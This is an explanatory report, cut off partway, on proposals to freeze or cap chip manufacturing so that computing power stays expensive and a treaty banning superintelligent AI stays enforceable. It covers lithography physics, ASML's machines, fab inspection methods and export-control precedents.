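# Freezing chip manufacturing to keep computing power from getting cheaper

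## What a manufacturing freeze is and who has proposed one

A manufacturing freeze is a rule that keeps chip factories from moving to more advanced technology, so that computing power stops getting cheaper. Its supporters mostly want it to help enforce a decades-long ban on the most powerful AI systems. Training such a system takes an enormous amount of calculation, and governments can police a ban more easily while that calculation is expensive and needs large buildings full of specialised chips. The electronics industry has steadily made calculation cheaper since the 1950s. A freeze would hold chip technology at today's level, which would prevent some of the further fall in price.

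No government has adopted a manufacturing freeze. The closest existing policy is US export controls, which keep AI chips and advanced chip-making machines out of certain countries. These controls hold back particular rivals while the rest of the industry continues to advance.

### Fabs, nodes and the price of compute

A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its machines print circuit patterns in layers on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Other machines then cut the wafers into chips. A foundry is a company that runs fabs and makes chips that other firms design. The most important foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. Nvidia, the American firm that designs most AI chips, owns no fabs and pays foundries to make its chips.

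The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node, labeled, for example, "7 nm" or "5 nm". The number once described the size of the smallest features on the chip, but today it is only a name. A new node usually packs more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same area, so a chip can do more work or use less electricity for the same work. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with very short-wavelength light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

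An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Its package also holds high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data quickly. Researchers usually use Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick and count other hardware in "H100-equivalents". Most accelerators are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants support, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development.

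The price of compute is what a buyer pays for a given amount of calculation, counting the chips, the electricity and the building over the hardware's working life. Researchers measure calculation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they would perform 10^22 operations, or ten thousand billion billion, in 7.3 days of realistic use. If the chips last four years, that job uses up one two-hundredth of their life, or about $2,500 of their value, not counting electricity and the building. A job of 10^24 operations, a hundred times as large, would occupy the same chips for two years and use up about $250,000 of their value.

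### Why a ban weakens as compute gets cheaper

The MIRI draft would forbid every training run above 10^24 operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of compute halves every two years. After twenty years, a forbidden run that once used up $250,000 worth of chips would use up about $250 worth. Initially, only an organisation with money and a supplier of specialised hardware could break the rule, but by then a hobbyist could. Violations would also be harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, an Existential Risk Observatory study of how governments could enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above roughly ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and doubt that satellite surveillance works below that. As violations need less space, they expect the search for hidden hardware to fail before any other part of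 enforcement. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller machines and eventually household computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly wrong.

The cost of a training run is the number of operations it needs multiplied by the price of each operation. Cheaper chips lower the price, and AI researchers keep reducing the number. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability fall to a third each year. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of the yearly improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold, and he considers the gains almost impossible to reverse. A manufacturing freeze affects only the price of operations, so anyone who proposes one also needs a way to address this algorithmic progress. MIRI proposes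 a ban on some AI research.

### Berglas and Gwern

The idea predates the current AI boom. Between 2009 and 2012 the computer scientist Anthony Berglas circulated a paper calling for a moratorium on producing faster computers. He thought nobody could stop the spread of software, and that once the field came close to artificial intelligence, a small team of clever programmers anywhere could take the last step. But making chips took large investments, big teams from many specialities and extremely precise machinery. "Just make it illegal to build the chips," he wrote, and AI would not have the computing power it needed. He cited nuclear fuel as a precedent. A crude bomb is relatively easy to build with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but bombs are rare because the fuel is hard to make and controlled.

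Berglas later gave up the idea. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who surveyed proposals for dealing with the risks of human-level AI, reported from personal communication that he no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent such AI. They gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether he had come to doubt that factories could be controlled or that governments would try.

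*Slowing Moore's Law* (Gwern, 2012) makes the case more fully. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, discovered Berglas's paper only after writing his own. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Gwern used the name loosely for the entire long-term improvement in computing. He was less interested in a ban on AI than in the order in which technologies arrive, since slower hardware would delay the emulation of human brains on computers.

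He argues that the pace of Moore's law affects which kinds of software people can create, AI in particular, and that semiconductor production is concentrated in very few places, which are highly vulnerable to states but not to terrorists. He concludes that a state or coalition of states can steer Moore's law by acting on the factories.

Gwern described two ways to keep computing power from getting cheaper. One is to end chip research. Manufacturers could still cut some waste from their existing lines, but prices would soon approach a floor that only new discoveries could lower. The other is to remove the fabs while research continues. The knowledge could not then be used at scale, because people could make chips only by hand and in small batches. Milder measures would come first. A government might withhold subsidies from hardware research, then regulate it, then penalise it.

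Gwern argued that Moore's law's sixty-year record is weak evidence that it would be hard to stop, because nobody had tried. The chip industry had enjoyed peace in the countries that mattered and generous government support, and had never faced a determined opponent. He also argued that if rules drove production into many smaller factories, the loss of economies of scale would make each chip more expensive, which is what the regulator wants. As evidence of those economies, he reproduced a 2012 slide showing 20 manufacturers at the old 130 nm node and only 5 at 22/20 nm. The chief executive of the chip maker GlobalFoundries estimated in 2017 that a fab would cost $10 to 12 billion for 7 nm and $14 to 18 billion for 5 nm.

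Gwern cited accidents as evidence that progress can stall. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba memory plant, and an analyst put the loss at 7.5% of the world's flash memory output for the quarter. In October 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that handled a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. The backup company Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, paid 4 cents a gigabyte in September 2011 and did not get that price again until September 2013. Its cost per gigabyte fell 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, before the floods, but only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017.

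The flood is only suggestive evidence. Gwern himself noted that mergers had left the hard-drive industry with three manufacturers, and that weaker competition could explain much of the slower decline. The comparison is also limited because a flood destroys capacity temporarily and imposes no ban.

He argued that slowing computers was feasible but said he could not show that it was desirable, because more expensive processors would hurt people in poor countries and delayed growth leads to deaths. He thought China was very unlikely to agree to any such plan, and he was almost certain that no country would ever bomb a fab to delay AI.

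### Proposals since 2024

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, gives an argument that would also support a freeze in the long-term policy section of the October 2024 version of its proposal. Better hardware and algorithms make training exponentially cheaper, and it may one day be possible to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. The group therefore wants governments to consider limiting advances in hardware, for example by restricting lithography, chip design and new kinds of computer, such as quantum machines and chips that calculate with light. Limits on lithography would come very close to a cap on process nodes, but the group gives no node, date or method.

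A few months earlier, Burns (2024), in *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*, had made a similar proposal for different reasons. William Burns, a writer on science policy, objected to the heat and energy use of ever denser chips. He proposed limiting how tightly transistors are packed, based on "computational sufficiency", meaning as much computing as society needs and no more. His argument does not involve catastrophe from AI. He also reported that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009 and every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, as a by-product of packing transistors more tightly. If he is right about the cause, a limit on density would slow the fall in both the electricity cost of computing and the cost of chips. Burns gives no figure for the limit and expects it to emerge from political argument.

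The most detailed text is Article VI of the MIRI draft treaty, from November 2025. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to carry out inspections and an Executive Council to make decisions. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing and packaging, to its installation in a declared data centre. Where they could not do so, production would stop until they could. Parties could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but transferring chip-making equipment would require the Council's consensus. Scher and colleagues restrict equipment more tightly than chips because a chip is useful for a few years while a production line makes chips for many, and because a country might join the treaty, build up an industry and then leave.

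Paragraph 7 is the closest the article comes to a cap. It lets the Executive Council limit the total annual production of AI chips, with limits loose enough to replace ageing hardware and allow modest expansion. The purpose is to prevent a "breakout", in which a country withdraws from the treaty and builds a superintelligence before others can stop it. This concern is about how many chips exist at one time, which is different from the concern that each chip gets cheaper over the decades. The article does not prevent a fab from moving to the next process node.

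As a harsher fallback, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could ban all production of new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Such a ban would also give up everything useful those chips would have done. The treaty notes that accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contain the same fallback in almost the same words.

Other proposals start with the halt. *We need a hardware moratorium now* (Knaan Harpaz, 2026) proposes stopping the production and sale of new AI accelerators for data-centre training clusters, through export controls on EUV machines and agreements on chip fabrication. Itay Knaan Harpaz, the chief technology officer of a software company, bases his argument on open models, which developers publish for anyone to run. By the estimates he cites, they trail the best closed systems by three to fifteen months,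 and anyone can remove their safety training for a few dollars. Others can therefore soon match what a careful company achieves without taking the same care. He thinks hardware is the only place to intervene because fabs, unlike data centres, are hard to hide.

He expects the halt to cost trillions of dollars, because the same chips serve weather forecasting, medical imaging and scientific computing, though existing machines would keep working. He also lists ways it could fail. China might refuse, and existing stockpiles might already suffice for a dangerous training run. Better algorithms might make such runs possible on ordinary hardware, or models might become more capable by computing for longer on each question, which needs no large training cluster. The last two are serious problems for any limit on manufacturing, because halting new production would not prevent them.

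The most drastic option is dismantling, which means closing the leading fabs and removing the accelerators that already exist. A country that broke an agreement might move quickly if its chips and factories were still in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They nonetheless chose the permissive version, which relies on inspection and a willingness to enforce, to keep the benefits of today's AI. Supporters of dismantling answer that inspection will be harder later, when there are more chips and more owners, and that compensation could reduce the companies' losses.

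Work from the second half of 2026 has not moved towards a freeze. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, chosen for their detailed enforcement measures. Six include tracking of chip production, but only two, the MIRI draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include a cap on it. The regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient would halt production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, with a wider halt as the last resort. In August 2026 Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, listed the key elements of a plan for restraint, which include close tracking of chip production but no cap.

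*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) supplies the argument for going further, although it concerns a different kind of plan. It analyses "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing hardware, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres, but compute keeps growing while both sides comply. A secret project would therefore reach the frozen frontier faster late in the pause than at the start, even though the gap in ability is the same. That may be tolerable over five years, but the growth in compute would matter far more over several decades.

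### Six kinds of cap

People use "freeze", "moratorium" and "cap" loosely, and the proposals above would stop different things. The table sorts them by what each would hold fixed.

| Version | What it freezes | What can still improve | Nearest published proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node freeze | The most advanced process that any fab may use | Chip design, packaging, memory, yields, the number of fabs; algorithms | PauseAI, as something to consider |
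| Ban on new fab capacity | The number of wafers that the industry can process | The node, where owners upgrade existing fabs; chip design; algorithms | None in full; Scher and colleagues restrict transfers of equipment |
| Production quota | The number of AI accelerators made in a year | The performance of each accelerator; all other chips; algorithms | Scher and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues |
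| Limit on chip performance | The speed or transistor density of any one chip | The cost of making chips under the limit, and their number; algorithms | Berglas, for speed; Burns, for density |
| Full halt | All production of new AI accelerators | Manufacturing for phones and other uses; use of the existing stock; algorithms | Knaan Harpaz; the fallback of Scher and colleagues |
| Dismantling | Leading-edge production, with removal of existing accelerators | Older production lines; algorithms, though with less hardware to test them on | Gwern's second lever; Scher and colleagues weigh it and decline |

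These categories overlap somewhat. Berglas asked for a moratorium on faster computers, which taken literally would let factories keep making computers at existing speeds, but he also spoke of outlawing the chips. Burns's limit on density would act much like a node freeze, because a new node mainly offers greater density.

A ban on new fabs would also leave owners free to modernise existing ones. Gwern recorded that Intel spent $2 billion upgrading one plant in 2007 and another $2.5 billion on the same plant in 2009 and 2010. To keep manufacturers from moving to a more advanced process node, the ban would have to cover new machines as well as new buildings.

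A quota on the number of chips does not cap the computing power added each year, which also depends on the performance of each chip. If a treaty held production to one million accelerators a year and the performance of new accelerators doubled every two years, the computing power added each year would be 32 times as large after a decade, without any breach of the treaty. A quota in H100-equivalents would prevent this. MIRI's draft already uses that unit to decide which clusters must go into declared facilities, but paragraph 7 refers only to the "total annual production of AI chips" and does not specify a unit.

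Accelerators can also move to newer nodes sooner after a quota ends than after a node freeze ends. Under a quota, factories that make phone processors keep moving to new nodes, so accelerator designers can order chips on the newest one as soon as the quota lapses. After a node freeze, the industry would first have to develop the missing generations.

Most proposals to limit manufacturing call for quotas or halts. Only PauseAI and Burns ask for something near a pure node freeze, PauseAI in a single sentence and Burns for energy reasons, and most detailed plans for an AI agreement contain no production limit. One likely reason is that a limit could also restrict chips that aren't meant for AI. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the processes behind AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but that inspectors can easily tell the two apart by an accelerator's large high-bandwidth memory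 and specialised matrix circuits. A quota or a halt can therefore single out AI chips, while a cap on the node applies to every chip that would have used the next node.

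## How lithography machines and a few foundries could enforce a cap

Inspectors could enforce a cap on the process node by counting the machines that print the finest patterns, which is feasible because one company makes all of them. They could also measure the patterns themselves, which stay on every finished chip.

### How light sets the limit

ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the company's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle that a fab repeats in much the same way for each layer of a chip. Machines cover the wafer with a film of material and a coat of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern, usually at four times its final size. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image onto the wafer. Baking and developing fix the pattern in the photoresist, gases etch away the excess material,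 and the fab strips off the remaining photoresist. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which can take up to six months.

Light spreads out when it passes through narrow gaps. A mask with closely spaced lines therefore splits the light into separate beams, and closer lines produce a wider angle between the beams. The lens must catch at least two neighbouring beams to rebuild the lines on the wafer. If it catches only one, the wafer receives an even glow with no pattern. Shorter wavelengths help because the beams spread less, and a wider lens helps because it catches beams at steeper angles. Engineers combine these effects in one formula:

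half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the illumination, the shapes on the mask and the quality of the photoresist.

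For a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25. The sines of the angles of two neighbouring beams differ by wavelength/pitch, and the lens accepts a range of sines 2 × NA wide. At the smallest pitch, the two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, so the pitch is wavelength / (2 × NA). Half the pitch is then 0.25 × wavelength / NA.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | k1 in practice | Half-pitch | Half-pitch if k1 reached 0.25 |
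|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 0.28 | about 40 nm | about 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 0.32 | about 13 nm | about 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 0.32 | about 8 nm | about 6 nm |

Immersion machines hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the most a lens can reach in air. EUV machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors, because air and glass absorb light of such a short wavelength. High-NA machines, the newest EUV machines, gather a wider cone of light. The industry gives their resolution as 8 nm, according to LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*.

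A cap could rely on EUV machines because they can print 13 nm features in one pass, while older machines can only get down to about 40 nm. A fab without EUV machines has to print a layer in several passes to get comparable features, which costs more and spoils more chips, although Chinese manufacturers have made advanced chips this way.

### A few companies and a few hundred machines

ASML sells few EUV machines, and each is very expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Tom's Hardware also reported that ASML shipped 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 that year, not counting High-NA machines. Output was lower in earlier years, so a worldwide register of EUV machines would have a few hundred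 entries.

That number will grow quickly. ASML plans to add 30% to its EUV capacity in 2027 and is investigating another 30% for 2028, which would raise annual output to about 85 machines and then about 110. Those two years would add more machines than the previous three. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030.

Only ten High-NA machines were running at the start of September 2026, at four customers, and three more were on their way, according to TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026).

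Three companies run the most advanced production lines for processors. TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, according to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the points where governments could control the chip supply. Samsung and Intel make most of the other leading-edge processors. Intel is the furthest along with High-NA EUV machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel's Oregon site uses them to print some layers of its 18A process. Intel sells the resulting laptop processors, and its yield, the share of chips that work, matches its yield on ordinary EUV machines.

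Memory production is just as concentrated. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and all three rely on EUV for its newest versions, according to Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time*. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Controlling EUV machines would therefore affect both the processor and the memory in an AI accelerator, but a rule that froze only the manufacturing process for processors would let memory keep improving.

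A cap would also depend on only a few countries. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales that quarter, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%. The Netherlands controls ASML's exports, and ASML develops its projection optics with the German company Zeiss. A freeze on EUV would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. China has no EUV machines from ASML, so its participation would matter mainly for older equipment and for machines it develops itself.

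### Parts, servicing and upgrades

ASML supplies spare parts, software and maintenance for its machines after it sells them. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a quarter of its revenue. A government that controls ASML can therefore put pressure on fabs that already own ASML's machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese fabs' yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their machines. This is a forecast about a ban that has not taken effect, and a fab with a large stock of spare parts might last longer.

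PauseAI also repeats a claim that ASML's machines have remote kill-switches, intended mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and concludes that in some ways "the Pause button is already built". PauseAI is a campaign group, so its word is weak evidence for a technical claim. Even a working switch would do little for everyday enforcement, because it stops a machine completely and a cap is meant to let fabs keep producing.

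Governments could not wait for lithography machines to wear out. ASML says about 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. It plans to support one model from the early 1990s, the PAS 5500, until at least 2035. To do so, it has had to redesign obsolete electronics and recover knowledge that retiring engineers took with them. A freeze lasting decades would need the same effort for EUV machines, so governments would have to keep ASML and its suppliers in business while forbidding them to sell better products.

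### Registering machines and controlling what reaches them

Enforcement would probably start with a register of each EUV machine's model and location. ASML installs the machines and maintains most of them, so it could supply nearly all of this information. The equipment rule in the MIRI draft treaty would give governments a legal basis for controlling new sales.

Governments would then stop or ration shipments. High-NA machines are the easiest to stop because there are so few of them, but a ban on them would not keep every company at today's node. Intel plans to use them for its 14A process in 2028, and Samsung plans to use them in memory production the same year. TSMC does not plan to use them until 2030 or 2031. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the company will adopt them when they bring a "meaningful, measurable benefit", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking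 lithography tools examined*. Until then, TSMC expects to keep improving its chips with the EUV machines it already has. A ban on High-NA would slow Intel first and might not affect TSMC, the largest producer of AI chips, for several years.

Rationing ordinary EUV machines would act like a ban on new fabs, limiting the number of wafers but not the node. It would also not limit the capacity that ASML adds to existing machines. The company raised the speed of its main EUV model from 160 to 220 wafers an hour and has upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to match. Its next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 an hour.

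Upgrades also make it hard to separate maintenance from improvement. Many of ASML's upgrade packages improve overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lines up with the next. Better overlay reduces defects, but a fab also needs it to split a layer into more exposures and print finer features. Regulators could allow fabs to replace worn parts only with identical ones, but that rule would fail once the supplier stopped making the old part, as often happens over 30 years.

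Chipmakers can also print finer features without new machines. ASML's software for computational lithography calculates how to distort the shapes on the mask so that they print correctly, which lowers k1 in the formula and gives an unchanged 0.33 NA machine finer resolution. If chipmakers cut k1 from 0.32 to 0.25, the half-pitch would fall from about 13 nm to about 10 nm, and about 64% more features would fit in the same area. Real processes will stop short of that floor with a single exposure, but a fab can go below it with repeated exposures. A register of machines therefore cannot by itself keep fabs from moving to a smaller node.

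### Writing down the permitted process

Governments would also have to define the process they are freezing, and they cannot use node names, because each foundry chooses its own. If a treaty banned everything below "3 nm", a foundry could develop a denser process and sell it as a new version of 3 nm.

A treaty could set minimum pitches, which inspectors can measure. For example, it could set the minimum distance from the center of one metal wire to the next at 26 nm, twice the 13 nm half-pitch of an ordinary EUV machine. Fabs could print such wires in one exposure on permitted machines. Anyone who wanted finer wires would need a High-NA machine, repeated exposures or better correction software, and inspectors could measure the resulting pitch on the chip whichever method was used.

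Transistor density can still rise when the wire pitch is fixed. Designers build logic circuits from standard blocks arranged in rows, and each row's height equals its number of wire tracks times the wire pitch. At a pitch of 26 nm, a six-track row is 156 nm high and a five-track row is 130 nm high, so removing one track fits 20% more blocks into the same area without breaking the pitch rule. Manufacturers can also stack transistors. ASML reports that two-dimensional shrinking is slowing and that its customers are turning to three-dimensional designs.

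A limit on transistors per square millimetre, like the one Burns proposed, would cover these methods. But density varies widely within a chip, since memory blocks pack transistors more tightly than ordinary logic, so the parties would have to agree on which part to measure. They could use a standard test circuit, but a manufacturer could design its test circuit badly on purpose. Measuring the densest regions of chips on sale would be harder to cheat. The most workable rule would probably combine minimum pitches, which an inspector can check quickly, with a density limit to cover what the pitches miss.

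### Inspecting fabs

An inspector inside a fab could start by checking the masks before the fab prints any wafers. A mask usually carries its pattern at four times the final size, so a 26 nm pitch on the chip appears as a 104 nm pitch on the mask. Checking each mask separately would catch a forbidden pattern printed in one exposure, but a fab can split a layer over two masks, each with a permitted pitch, and still print a forbidden pitch on the wafer. Inspectors would have to compare all the masks for the same layer.

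Inspectors could use machine records to find extra exposures. Suppose a permitted process needs 20 EUV exposures per wafer and a fab processes 30,000 wafers a month. Its EUV machines should record about 600,000 exposures a month. If they recorded 750,000, the fab might be exposing some layers twice, making undeclared wafers or redoing a lot of failed work. Inspectors could also check the total against the register. A machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour can make at most about 158,000 exposures a month, so a fab with four of them could make at most about 634,000.

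Ordinary work on yield would make these records harder to interpret. A capped fab would keep trying to reduce defects, and a treaty that forbade it would be absurd. But engineers reduce defects by controlling line widths and overlay more precisely, and that precision also prepares a fab for finer patterns. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography machines at about 40%, against the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A fab that closed that gap would halve the wafer cost of each working chip without changing the node.

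Getting inspectors into fabs would also be difficult. PauseAI rates fab inspections as feasible but notes that they require significant resources and the host country's consent. Inspectors would also see process recipes, which are among the industry's most valuable secrets, and companies would worry about leaks to competitors. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reading only pitches and exposure counts, but that would make it easier for a fab to hide violations.

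### Checking finished chips

Finished chips give the strongest evidence, because a manufacturer cannot hide the pitch of a chip it has sold. A laboratory can buy the chip, cut through it and photograph the cross-section with an electron microscope. Commercial laboratories already do this to learn how competitors make their products. The test needs no access to the fab or cooperation from the manufacturer, and it works whether the fab used EUV, repeated DUV exposures or a machine from an unknown supplier.

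If a wafer takes six months to finish, a fab could be making forbidden chips for that long before inspectors could buy one to examine. Inspectors would also need samples from government data centres, because a government could make accelerators for its own use and never sell any. Photographing one chip also does not show how many others exist.

This test would miss almost all research, because research wafers are never sold. Chipmakers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025, before any of those machines was in regular production, and Intel alone had passed one million by the third quarter of 2026. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. If a node freeze covers only production, companies can keep developing the next node on pilot lines and have it ready when the freeze ends. A treaty could slow that development by limiting the number of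 wafers a pilot line may process each month, but universities and institutes would keep publishing research on materials and transistor designs. Stopping that too would require the ban on chip research that Gwern described, which is much more intrusive than a rule about factories.

### Printing chips without ASML

Enforcing a cap through ASML depends on nobody else learning to print equally fine patterns. Several groups are trying, but by late 2026 none had shown it could make leading-edge processors in volume.

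Substrate, an American start-up, makes the boldest claims. Its machine uses a compact particle accelerator to produce X-rays, which have shorter wavelengths than EUV light. According to 莊's Chinese-language report, *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影*, Substrate has printed 12 nm features that vary by about 0.25 nm across a wafer, and it expects to need only one exposure per layer. The company says its machine costs $50 million, about a tenth of the price of a High-NA machine, and produces results that match High-NA.

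These are the company's own figures, and printing lines is far short of making a working chip. X-rays pass through most materials, so Substrate has to develop new photoresists, masks and optics, and stray rays can damage transistors. The experts whom 莊 cites expect it to need at least five more years. Howells (2026), in *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*, thinks moving from a laboratory demonstration to reliable volume production could take a decade or more, as it did for EUV. Both estimates fall well within a freeze of several decades. Substrate also plans to run its own fabs in the United States and keep its machines for its own use, so a treaty that controlled only the sale of lithography machines would not cover them.

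Another American company, xLight, wants to use a particle accelerator as a light source for EUV machines. Its design, a free-electron laser, sends fast electrons through a row of magnets, which makes them give off intense light. 莊 describes this as research meant to extend the life of ASML's tools, so success would leave ASML's monopoly in place. But a brighter source could let each machine process more wafers, so a freeze would have to treat it as an upgrade.

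Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into soft resist. No lens forms an image, so the resolution formula does not apply. Liu (2026) reports in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* that the company says it can mass-produce optical chips, which process light signals, this way without DUV machines. Specialists disagree about the method's performance at high volume, its yields and its suitability for other kinds of chips. An optical chip is a much easier test of the method than an AI processor with billions of transistors.

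China also has an EUV programme. A Chinese start-up has demonstrated a prototype light source with 15 watts of output, but Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes it as years from viability.

Early in a freeze, enforcement could rely on ASML, since any rival would need several years to reach volume production. Later, it would have to rely on measuring finished chips, which works no matter who built the lithography machines.

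### What export controls have shown

Governments have restricted lithography equipment since 2019, which gives some evidence of how allies and targets behave. That year the Dutch government, under heavy US pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine there. This is the most encouraging precedent for a freeze, because one supplier and one government were enough to deny a technology to a country that badly wanted it.

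The controls on DUV machines have been much less effective. Dutch restrictions reached the most advanced DUV models in 2023, and in September 2024 the Netherlands added two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, as Evertiq reported in *China 'dissatisfied' with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*. Chinese companies bought heavily among the models that remained legal, spending more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion.

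If governments announced a cap a year before it took effect, chipmakers would spend that year buying machines and upgrades. To prevent this, governments would have to stop shipments on the day of the announcement or count purchases made after it against each company's allowance.

Controls also encourage the target country to build its own machines. Chinese suppliers' share of the chip-making tools bought in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) reports that Chinese firms planned to make five DUV lithography machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML can make far more, about 130 immersion machines a year, but other governments cannot register, ration or switch off the machines that China builds.

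Allies cooperate more reluctantly as the controls widen. The Netherlands added certain measurement and inspection machines to its list in January 2025, and in November the European Union extended the licence requirement for DUV immersion machines to all its members. In April 2026, a bipartisan group in the US Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would have given the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines. If they refused, the United States could have applied its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also have ended ASML's servicing of restricted machines in China.

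The Dutch government rejected the bill as a violation of its sovereignty. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," said the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, referring to the town where ASML is based. The European Commission also called on Congress to drop the bill. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared it for inclusion in the annual defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The revised version would require companies to get American permission for servicing, rather than ban it outright, and would give allies eight months to comply.

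Critics of the servicing ban think it would backfire. If ASML's engineers left, Chinese companies could take the machines apart, hire ASML's local staff and copy what they found. The threat to stop maintenance is therefore most effective before anyone carries it out. Under a freeze, governments would probably save it for fabs that broke the rules, and would want to inspect a fab before cutting off its maintenance.

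China can also put pressure on ASML. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earth elements, which ASML needs for magnets in its machines, and then suspended the restrictions until November 2026 as part of a trade agreement. ASML said the restrictions had not materially affected its customers.

These controls all leave ASML free to sell its best machines to someone. Sales of EUV machines to Taiwan and South Korea grew while the Netherlands blocked them to China, so cooperation cost the Dutch relatively little. A node freeze would stop ASML from selling better machines to any customer, and it would most need the consent of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, where ASML's largest customers operate. But it would treat China the same as everyone else, which would remove Beijing's main objection to the present controls. The Netherlands has refused EUV sales to China for years under American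 pressure, but that is not evidence that Washington would accept the same limit on Intel.

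## How much of the fall in the price of compute comes from manufacturing

Compute would still get cheaper under a perfectly enforced node freeze, because new process nodes are only one of several causes of the fall in its price. Over ten years, a freeze would probably prevent about half of the fall, but under plausible assumptions the share ranges from almost none to about four fifths.

### The terms in the price

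Written as a formula, the price of compute has six terms:

price of compute = (chip price + housing + lifetime electricity) / (speed × working life × utilisation)

Housing covers the server around the chip, the network, and a share of the building and its cooling. Speed is the chip's peak rate of calculation, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak reached in real work.

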